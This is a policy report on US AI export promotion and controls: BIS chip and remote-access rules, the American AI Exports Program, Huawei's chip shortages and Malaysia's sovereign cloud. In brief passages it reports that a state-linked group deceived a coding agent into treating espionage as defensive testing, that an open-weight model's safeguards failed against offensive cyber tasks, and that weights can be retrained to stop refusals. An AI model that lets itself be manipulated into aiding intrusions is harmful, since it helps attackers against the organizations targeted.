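# Exporting American AI to regions where China competes while protecting sensitive AI technology

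## What is exported, what a licence controls, and where the aims conflict

The United States both promotes and restricts exports of its artificial intelligence (AI) technology. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department named 33 packages of American AI products for US diplomats to offer abroad (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). On the same day, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule limiting where advanced AI chips may go and who may use them remotely (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that the United States promotes worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commerce and keeps sensitive technology from uses that threaten its security.

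Officials who favor exports want more than revenue. "We want the entire world to be running on an American artificial intelligence stack," White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2025, in a remark quoted in a study of the Gulf agreements by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. According to CSET's analysts, such deals are supposed to bring markets for American chips and cloud services, foreign capital for American AI development, infrastructure that ties a region to American suppliers instead of Chinese ones, and some influence over the rules other countries adopt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the case for restriction in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), citing the danger that rivals would use American computing power to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.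 A Gulf data center full of American chips may keep a Chinese supplier out of the market while also making those chips accessible to a Chinese customer.

Federal agencies now often write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others write AI. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 requiring the term in official communications. The order's stated reason is that current systems far exceed what the older name suggested, but Hindustan Times says Trump wanted to improve the technology's poor public image (*Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, so the term does not refer to a hypothetical machine that outthinks people (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). Some agencies were still writing AI in early December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence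 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### The AI stack and four forms of access

The industry calls the layers of an AI system a stack, and suppliers can sell them together or separately. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited companies to offer "full-stack" packages. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the five layers a package had to contain: chips, servers and related infrastructure; data pipelines and labeling systems; models; security measures; and applications for specific purposes such as health care or education.

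A full stack can be exported without shipping hardware. Stan writes that the package from Salesforce, an American business-software company, runs on the company's own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, with data-governance software from Informatica and a mixture of Salesforce's models and other firms'. A foreign ministry could use all five layers of such a package without owning any chips. For purposes of control, which parts pass into the customer's possession matters more than what the package is called. There are four common arrangements.

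**Buying chips.** The customer takes delivery of the hardware and installs it in a data center. The seller knows the buyer, the delivery address and whatever the contract or licence requires the buyer to report, but does not ordinarily see what the chips compute. It can decline further orders and withdraw technical support, but it cannot recover the hardware without help from the buyer or from the authorities in the buyer's country, who may refuse. In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, raised the possibility that a host government might seize data centers if it believed a major breakthrough was near, citing Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as a precedent.

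Who operates a data center matters a great deal, because chips can leave the United States and still be under American management. Under the agreement in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 advanced chips may go to Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar that American companies operate.

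**Renting computing power.** In remote access, the chips stay with a data center operator and the customer uses them over a network. The operator can see who holds the account and how much capacity it uses, and can cut the customer off at once, but may know little about the customer's work. It also cannot take back the results, because a customer who has trained a model on rented chips can copy the file elsewhere before the account closes. An American chipmaker that sells to a Malaysian operator knows only what the operator is willing or obliged to disclose about its customers.

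For years American law treated renting chips differently from buying them. BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity exports nothing, because it ships no commodity, software or technology to the user; WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore rented time on them in neighboring countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

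**Using a hosted model.** The supplier keeps the model on its servers, and the customer sends requests and receives answers. This gives the supplier the most control. It can monitor use, refuse requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers already given. Monitoring also has limits. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a group Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive security testing and had targeted about thirty organizations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

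Withdrawal, by contrast, works very well, but it can affect more users than intended. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

**Holding the weights.** Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The supplier cannot see or stop this use. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the file, the supplier does not even know who the users are.

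The separation between using a hosted model and holding its weights is less secure abroad than it appears in a contract. An American company may serve its model from a data center in the customer's region, for speed or because the customer insists, which puts the weights on foreign soil. Carnegie Endowment analysts warn that physical access would make it easier for the host state to steal the weights. They note that Saudi agents took sensitive information from inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and expect that such an operation would be easier in Saudi Arabia.

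### How export control works

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS implements through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations cover shipments from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports"), and handing an item to a new user within the same foreign country ("transfers"). They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can restrict a sale between two foreign companies.

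An exporter begins with the control list, where each entry has a number, a technical description and a reason for control. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090, and the stated reason for the destination controls on them is "regional stability", according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). These rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. Model weights also had an entry, 4E091, under a January 2025 rule that BIS never enforced. The November 2026 rule deleted that entry, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

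Whether the sale of a listed item needs a licence also depends on the destination, and BIS sorts countries into lettered groups for this purpose. Group A:5 contains close partners. The D groups contain countries that raise a particular concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can be in several groups at once. China is in D:5, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way.

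In October 2023 BIS brought the Gulf states under the chip controls by extending its licence requirement to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, apart from those in two groups of partners. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists all six Gulf monarchies among the affected countries: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. None of the six was in D:5, where applications faced a presumption of denial. For most destinations outside D:5, BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval, unless the goods were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

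BIS drew the 2023 list from groups other than D:3, the one country group that concerns chemical and biological weapons, so membership in D:3 does not determine where AI chips may go. A Gulf state's presence on the list is therefore no evidence that the state is or was in D:3, and the list does not show which of the six belong there.

A sale to a country that raises no concern can still need a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item, or for whom. This is an end-use control, and it normally applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the use, which includes having good reason to know. The November rule created one for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this control, unusually, can apply long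 after delivery, because chips that an operator installed lawfully may need a new authorization if the operator later takes on such a customer. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports require a licence even when they otherwise would not.

Finally, BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it. Practitioners call these "is-informed" letters because the requirement applies as soon as BIS informs the company of the risk, without a published rule. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic likewise applied to one company, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing the two models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States.

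A licence usually comes with conditions. Commerce's agreement with Qatar includes conditions on physical security, remote access and know-your-customer checks, which cover who a data center's customers are and who owns or controls them, and BIS is to monitor compliance. If a buyer breaks such conditions, the chips remain where they are, so the government's power lies mainly in what it can withhold or punish afterwards. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

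### Diversion and misuse

Discussions of these controls often conflate two hazards that call for different measures, diversion and misuse. Diversion occurs when an approved buyer passes controlled technology to an unapproved one, and the fear is that it will end up with a rival state, above all China. The rival can also get much the same benefit by using chips remotely, without any transfer of hardware. Misuse is harm that a user does with AI, whoever the user is. Someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent or a pathogen may be an American or a paying customer in a friendly country.

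The November rule aims to limit a rival's access to computing power, but BIS cited weapons of mass destruction among its reasons. That argument is sound for a state weapons program that wants to train and run its own models, which takes a great deal of computing power. It does not apply to an individual who misuses AI alone. The data center control depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and it applies only above a high volume of use. Someone in Europe who asks a chatbot about toxins meets neither condition. The customer checks have the same gap. Holland & Knight describe a duty to establish whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau own or control a data center's customers, but a customer with acceptable owners can pass that check almost regardless of what it plans to do.

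The supplier of a hosted model can guard against misuse by training it to refuse questions about making nerve agents and filtering any answers that get through. This may well hinder someone who wants to poison people, but it has no effect on chips that a dealer in an approved country resells to a Chinese laboratory, because the laboratory will run a model of its own choosing.

The hazards can coincide, as in the espionage campaign of 2025, when the misuser was, by Anthropic's account, a rival state's own hacking group. The group needed only an ordinary hosted product; no chips were exported and no weights leaked. Some misuse is also beyond the reach of American export policy. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting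 offensive cyber operations. It performed well below the best American models, completing a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while those models succeeded six or seven times. The test concerned hacking, so its results cannot be applied to chemistry or biology, but it shows that a malicious user who is denied an American model may still have an alternative.

### Where the aims conflict

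For Washington, the safest sale is the one it can most easily revoke, but buyers see that revocability as a defect. In June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the most capable models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. They advise smaller countries to hedge with measures that include open-weight models and computing capacity under their own control. A government that takes this advice will ask American suppliers for chips and weights, the two forms of access that are hardest to take back, and may also ask a Chinese supplier.

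Restricting exports can therefore reduce the American influence that exports are meant to secure. Supporters of wide diffusion, as the Carnegie Endowment's analysts present their case, argue that if American companies may not run data centers in a country, China could offer its government better service and more sovereignty than a distant American cloud. Advocates of tight control answered in 2024 that China could not make enough leading-edge chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export any, so a refused buyer would have nowhere else to go. The analysts noted that this answer depended on conditions at the time, and it can be checked against China's chip supply since then.

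## What Chinese firms offer in contested markets, and whether American sales displace them

Supporters of faster exports argue that if American companies do not sell AI, Chinese companies will. The argument matters most in contested markets, where firms from both countries compete to supply AI. These include the Gulf states and much of Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. The argument assumes that an American sale displaces one a Chinese firm would otherwise have made. That can happen only if a Chinese firm could supply the product and the buyer would accept it. Chinese AI chips are scarce, while anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so the argument may hold for models but not for chips.

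### Chips

Huawei, the telecom-equipment and phone maker, designs China's leading AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. Ascend chips are also much less powerful than Nvidia's. Epoch uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the export rules, to convert both companies' output into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's projected production for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

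These figures are theoretical, and Epoch expects the gap in practice to be wider because Huawei's software makes poorer use of the hardware. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. Systems built this way use a lot of electricity. This makes them much less competitive wherever buyers can get American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

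Huawei cannot easily make more, because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | A stockpile of Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
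| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch expects Huawei to exhaust the stockpile in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Both analyses still project that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia for years.

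Satellite images also suggest that Chinese AI chips are scarce. Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch worked out the site's power from the size of its cooling equipment and used Huawei's sales to estimate that it holds some 113,000 Ascend chips. One site is weak evidence about exports, but it gives a sense of scale. A data center of the same size in the Gulf would use 7% or 8% of the chips Huawei makes in a year, while the Commerce Department's agreement with Qatar alone allows for up to 300,000 chips, a fifth of Huawei's 2026 output by number.

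Huawei gives a similar account. In a question-and-answer session that Huawei (2026) published in September, its rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company could not meet demand in China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He said it was supplying "quite limited" volumes to several countries where demand was very strong. Huawei has a motive to play down foreign sales that Washington regards as possible violations of its rules, but there are other signs of a shortage at home. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

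Xu did not name the countries, and the public record of foreign sales consists mostly of negotiations. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* reported that in 2025 Huawei was in talks with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority that one source called "advanced", while institutions in the United Arab Emirates had shown no interest. Huawei had also pursued a deal for about 3,000 chips in Malaysia. In June 2026 the head of its Latin American cloud business told the South China Morning Post that Huawei was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September Huawei was competing to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration was working on a counterbid, according to the Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite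 US warning*. The same article reported that no foreign government was known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

Despite this scarcity, Huawei could still make small sales. Malaysia has set aside 2 billion ringgit, about $494 million, for a project in which it may use Huawei chips. If it spent all of that on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch assumes for the 950DT, it would get about 25,000, less than 2% of Huawei's annual output. Huawei could probably spare that many to win a government customer, which would be good advertising, but it could not supply enough for the campuses planned in the Gulf.

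American sales to China could loosen this limit. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that since January 2026 Washington has been willing to consider applications to sell Chinese buyers the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. It warns that China could then build data centers abroad that compete with American ones. In that case, the United States would be supplying hardware for the Chinese offers that its exports to other countries are meant to displace.

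### Cloud services and networks

A Chinese company can sell cloud services abroad without exporting any of Huawei's Ascend chips, and it has an advantage with customers who already use its equipment. The Korean journalist 최 reports in *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토* that Telekom Malaysia, the state telecom company, works closely with Huawei on cloud infrastructure. American officials have this kind of relationship in mind when they say China must not come to dominate AI data centers as it did telecommunications.

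In AI computing, though, Chinese companies matter abroad mainly as customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimates that China has access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026, according to ServerNews. Huawei will produce 880,000 that year. The comparison is rough because it sets capacity in use against new production, but it suggests that China cannot be a large net supplier of AI computing to other countries. In Malaysia, people in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia lets its cloud partners do up to 49% of their business with Chinese customers.

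American companies are among the biggest builders of data centres in Malaysia. Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are the main clients of the Malaysian construction firms that Kenanga Investment Bank follows, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, describes the country's hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as "western-dominated".

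Investment figures are a poorer guide to market share than they seem. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* lists investment in Malaysia of about RM60 billion from the United States and about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore for the first nine months of 2026. Together, these sums exceed the RM123.5 billion that Malaysia approved for all data center and cloud projects, so they must include other industries. Money from Singapore may also belong to parent companies elsewhere.

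An American cloud company that opens a data center in Malaysia is therefore unlikely to displace a Chinese company with comparable AI chips of its own. It may well displace a local operator that would have rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. That would help keep computing power from China, which is a reason to want it, but it would not keep Chinese technology out of Malaysia. In Egypt, by contrast, Huawei is offering to build a data center.

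### Models

Chinese models spread with much less effort by the seller. Most of the leading ones are open-weight, including versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. People can use these models through a free app, through a hosting company, or on their own machines, and no dataset covers all three.

The broadest comparison between countries comes from Microsoft, which sells competing products. Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people who used any generative AI product during a given period. It adjusts anonymized records of activity on its own products for differences in devices and operating systems, internet access and population. It estimated that 16.3% of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half.

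Microsoft also estimated DeepSeek's share of use by country. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives 89% for China, 56% for Belarus and 49% for Cuba. These figures are poor evidence about displacement, because American services are restricted or hard to reach in those countries. DeepSeek is not beating American products there, and an American export drive could not displace it unless the restrictions changed.

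Africa is a better test because American services are more widely available there. Microsoft found that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as elsewhere, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek was often most common where it was the default chatbot on widely sold phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. This is a correlation, and price may matter as much, but it suggests that a phone maker's choice of default can affect use more than buyers' comparisons of models do.

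A high market share can also mean few users where AI adoption is low. iAfrica reports Microsoft's estimates that 8.7% of people in Kenya, 10.1% in Nigeria and 14.8% in Egypt used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5% across the Global North. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts only people aged 15 to 64 in these figures. If, hypothetically, DeepSeek had a fifth of Kenya's users, fewer than 2% of Kenyans in that age group would be using it. Most potential users in such a market have not yet chosen a supplier.

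Microsoft's method is probably least reliable where Chinese phones matter most. Microsoft cannot directly observe someone who uses a built-in chatbot on a Huawei phone and owns no device with Microsoft software, so its estimates for these users depend heavily on the adjustments. It also cannot observe a bank or ministry that runs Qwen on its own server.

Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models, rose from about 1% to about 15% in a year, according to figures from OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z that Nikkei reported. The figures cover only programmers who use this intermediary, so they leave out consumer apps, companies that buy directly from a model's developer, and anyone who has downloaded the weights. They are good evidence that programmers find Chinese models useful and cheap enough to adopt, but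 they do not measure the Chinese share in Africa, the Gulf or any other contested market. Neither OpenRouter's data nor Microsoft's would include a government choosing a model for its public services.

### Malaysia and the sovereign AI cloud

Malaysia has spent more than a year considering Chinese and American suppliers for public AI projects. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister announced a national program that would adapt models such as DeepSeek and run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the speech as evidence of Chinese competition to justify repealing the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. The minister's office later retracted the remarks about Huawei, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia.

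Malaysia's interest in Huawei's chips was real, however. In its 2026 budget the government announced a "sovereign AI cloud", a computing service under Malaysian control that would protect classified information and personal data from foreign laws. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the government was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C for the project but had signed nothing. 최 reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was uneasy about the US Cloud Act, which lets American courts and investigators demand data from American technology companies even when the servers are abroad. The government had reportedly also picked Telekom Malaysia, which already had ties to Huawei, as the main operator.

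The Cloud Act is a reason to avoid American cloud companies but not much of a reason to avoid American chips, because Telekom Malaysia could own and run Nvidia hardware itself. The government seems to have recognized this, since it was also considering a separate tender in which Nvidia and other American companies could bid more directly.

Washington had not refused to sell, either. It began requiring licences for advanced chip shipments to Malaysia only on 19 November 2026, more than two months after news of the Huawei plan appeared. Malaysia was considering Chinese chips while American ones were available, which one would not expect from the phrase "if America does not sell, China will". The terms on offer and the existing relationship with Huawei seem to have mattered more than any shortage of American chips.

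Huawei's offer had weaknesses too. It was proposing the 910C because its newer 950 line was still in limited production, but Epoch expects the memory stockpile for the 910C to run out in 2026, so Malaysia could have had trouble expanding the system later. American officials had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere might violate US export rules, and they also worried that Malaysia might process other governments' intelligence on Huawei equipment. Washington can therefore influence such a purchase by making the Chinese option risky as well as by offering a better one.

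In November the United States made its own offer. Trump and Anwar announced that the two countries would cooperate on the sovereign cloud, with $50 million in American support, about a tenth of the project's budget. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that Malaysia will still decide on the design, procurement and operation, and that American companies must go through its normal procurement process, so the announcement guaranteed them no contract. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that Huawei's bid helped Malaysia get American money on terms that left those choices open.

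While Malaysia's government considered Chinese chips for its most sensitive data, it was also paying for an American hosted model. In the budget speech of 9 October, Anwar discussed the sovereign cloud and promised young people 100,000 more free AI subscriptions, extending the scheme to applications such as ChatGPT, according to The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026). He also asked ministries and universities to contribute language data so that Malaysia could build its own AI.

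### Hedging and lock-in

Even Chinese developers commonly combine suppliers. DeepSeek and its domestic rivals still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, but use more Chinese hardware to run them. A data center abroad can also run a Chinese model on American chips, contrary to Washington's hopes. An analyst at RHB, a Malaysian bank, expects that cloud providers may respond to the November controls by buying chips from several suppliers. This is a sensible precaution for a buyer worried about losing access, though it means maintaining software for more than one kind of chip.

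In 2025, some American officials argued that Huawei's small offers were a reason for the United States to move quickly on the Gulf deals, before Huawei could lock in customers with a few chips and sell them many more later. Others replied that Nvidia's dominance gave Washington leverage to insist on stronger security conditions, as Advisor Perspectives' *Huawei seeks AI chip in Middle East* (2025) reports. The main question is how hard it would be for a customer to leave Huawei after a small first purchase.

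Current evidence suggests that lock-in favors Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A customer with a few thousand Huawei Ascend chips would have good reasons to switch if Nvidia chips became available. A state telecom company whose staff and networks already depend on Huawei might find switching harder, and a small first order from such a customer could matter a great deal.

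How much a buyer gives up by choosing Huawei also depends on how it plans to use the chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, but that the two may be about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for running a finished model. A government that wants to run a chatbot for its civil service gives up less by buying Chinese chips than one that hopes to train a model from scratch. The estimate assumes that the 950DT sells for $20,000, so a large price rise would put it behind the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar as well.

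Lock-in seems weakest for models. Programmers who use OpenRouter can send their next request to a different company's model, so the Chinese models' share, which rose from 1% to 15% in a year, could presumably fall as fast. Switching is harder for a ministry that has adapted a model to its own language and records, because it would have to repeat much of that work.

### Where displacement is likely

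American chip sales most plausibly displace Huawei's in small government projects. If an American company wins the contract in Malaysia or Egypt, it will probably have kept Huawei out. Displacement is doubtful for the large Gulf campuses, because Huawei does not have enough chips to build them. In 2024, advocates of tight control argued that a refused buyer would have nowhere else to go. That remains largely correct for orders of hundreds of thousands of chips but is wrong for orders of a few thousand. Data on Huawei's shipments by country and the losing bids in public tenders would settle much of this. The bids would show whether Huawei had offered a firm delivery date.

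An American cloud sale may displace a Chinese one where a government already buys its networks from Huawei and wants ordinary storage and software as well as AI. Displacement is much less likely in large-scale AI computing, where Chinese companies are mostly tenants. The most useful data would be Huawei's and Alibaba's cloud revenue by country, the loan terms attached to their bids, and the names of the customers in each data center. Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users.

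American companies could win over consumers who use DeepSeek because it came with their phones, and Malaysia's free subscriptions are one way to reach them. Displacing an open-weight model that an organization runs on its own machines is harder, because the American seller has to compete with a free model that is already installed. Selling the organization American chips would not displace that model. Researchers could survey phone users in Kenya or Nigeria to find out whether they chose their chatbot or kept the default. They would need to ask organizations which models are running on their servers, because download counts include copies that nobody uses.

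## How the US government promotes AI exports

Washington's main tool for winning contested markets is the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program. American companies assemble packages of AI products, Commerce approves some of them, and US diplomats offer the approved packages to foreign governments and businesses. The government does not buy or sell the packages. Companies with approved packages get help with licences, financing and introductions.

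President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320, signed on 23 July 2025. It was meant to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish the program, and the department announced the launch on the deadline, 21 October. At first, the department mostly sought advice on how the program should work. Companies had until 27 November to comment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Export Promotion Is Aim of New DOC Program* explains, and they could not propose export packages until 1 April 2026. Commerce had 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

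### What a package must contain

In April, the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the program, called for proposals from "pre-set" consortia, which are standing groups of companies that can offer the same package to many buyers. Each package had to cover all five layers of the AI stack, and the largest supplier by value in each layer had to join the consortium. One company could supply several layers.

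The lead company, or "anchor member", must be an American company with its main office in the United States, no foreign parent, and experience selling abroad. Foreign companies can join as ordinary members.

For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. A package can still win approval without meeting this threshold, or be rejected despite meeting it. Some leeway is probably necessary because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If Taiwanese chips made up 60% of a package's hardware value, the package could not reach 51% even if everything else were made in America, unless Commerce counted American chip design as an input.

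For a model to pass the 51% test, American people or companies must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to it. A foreign open-weight model can also qualify if an American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. A French open-weight model could therefore go into an American package, but a Chinese one could not, even if an American company supported it.

Consortia may not include members, subcontractors or local partners that are based in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, or that have majority owners there. The rule for owners of models omits the word "majority", so a small Chinese stake might disqualify a developer. The rule for hardware is looser in one respect, because applicants must disclose products from Chinese suppliers but the call for proposals does not expressly ban them. This may be why Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department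 Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the exclusion of Chinese technology as "near total".

These rules cover what the consortium sells but not how customers use it. A customer can buy only some of the layers, and could then run Alibaba's Qwen on its new American chips.

The Commerce Department made one concession to countries that want their own companies involved. In exceptional cases, it can approve a package in which a foreign company is the largest hardware supplier or provides the models, but only for sale in that company's home country. It calls these companies "National Champion Enterprises". They are different from the American "national champions" in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that the administration would give that title to more than two dozen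 US companies.

Applicants also had to name at least one target country or regional bloc, identify their foreign competitors there, and explain how the package would serve American interests. They did not need a buyer, but Commerce said a case would generally be stronger where demand was proven and American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. This comes close to testing whether American exports would displace technology from countries of concern. However, Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market, and naming Huawei as a competitor does not establish that Huawei has chips to deliver there.

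### From proposal to sale

Salesforce leads one of the approved consortia. Besides its cloud, data tools and models, it lists two security products and ready-made AI agents meant to handle customer service and case management for government offices and businesses.

An application like this one goes first to Commerce's National AI Center, now the National SI Center, where staff check that it is complete. The Secretary of Commerce then consults the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy and the White House science office, and decides whether approval is in the national interest. He considers whether the package complies with the rules, advances the aims of the executive order, is safe for national security and has sound cybersecurity. Commerce uses no scoring formula and set no limit on the number of packages. It intended to check each application within 14 business days and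 decide within another 60 days, so applicants who filed on the last day could expect an answer by about 19 September. Commerce announced its choices on 16 November.

Salesforce's package then went on what Commerce calls a menu, from which US commercial officers can offer it to buyers worldwide. Suppose a Gulf health ministry wants the agents to manage patients' appointments. If the agents run in data centers in the United States and the ministry uses them remotely, no chips leave the country and BIS may have nothing to license. If the ministry insists on keeping its data at home and the cloud provider has to install new advanced chips there, the shipment would probably need a license. BIS would examine the specific buyer and data center only in this second case.

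| Stage | Security check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the consortium | Ownership of members, subcontractors and local partners | Future customers |
| Application | Privacy and security measures, cybersecurity standards, likely export-control issues and the companies' compliance program | The end user, whom the applicant need not name |
| Secretary's decision | National security risks and cybersecurity | How a particular customer will use the package |
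| Finding a buyer | Commerce offers to help with sales to "trusted" buyers | Whether the buyer deserves trust; the call for proposals sets no test |
| Export licence, if the law requires one | Destination, end user and end use | Sales that need no licence |
| After delivery | Licence conditions and BIS's limits on remote access | Everything else; the program adds no inspections or reports of its own |

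The program thus does most of its checks before the customer is known. That is reasonable for a catalogue of standing offers as long as a licence review follows, but a purely hosted package may not get one.

### Misuse of models

Companies do not have to show at any stage that their models refuse dangerous requests. The call for proposals does not mention chemical or biological weapons, and its security criteria cover export controls, end uses, end users and cybersecurity. The two standards it names, the Cybersecurity Framework and a set of baseline security controls, come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and help organizations protect their systems from intrusion, theft and failure. A chatbot could run on a system that meets both standards and still help a user make a toxin.

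Commerce could consider misuse anyway, because its list of national security considerations ends with "other risk-mitigation considerations". The general export rules also still apply, including those against knowingly supplying a chemical or biological weapons program. But these rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer, and a ministry that offers a chatbot to the public may have millions of users the seller doesn't know.

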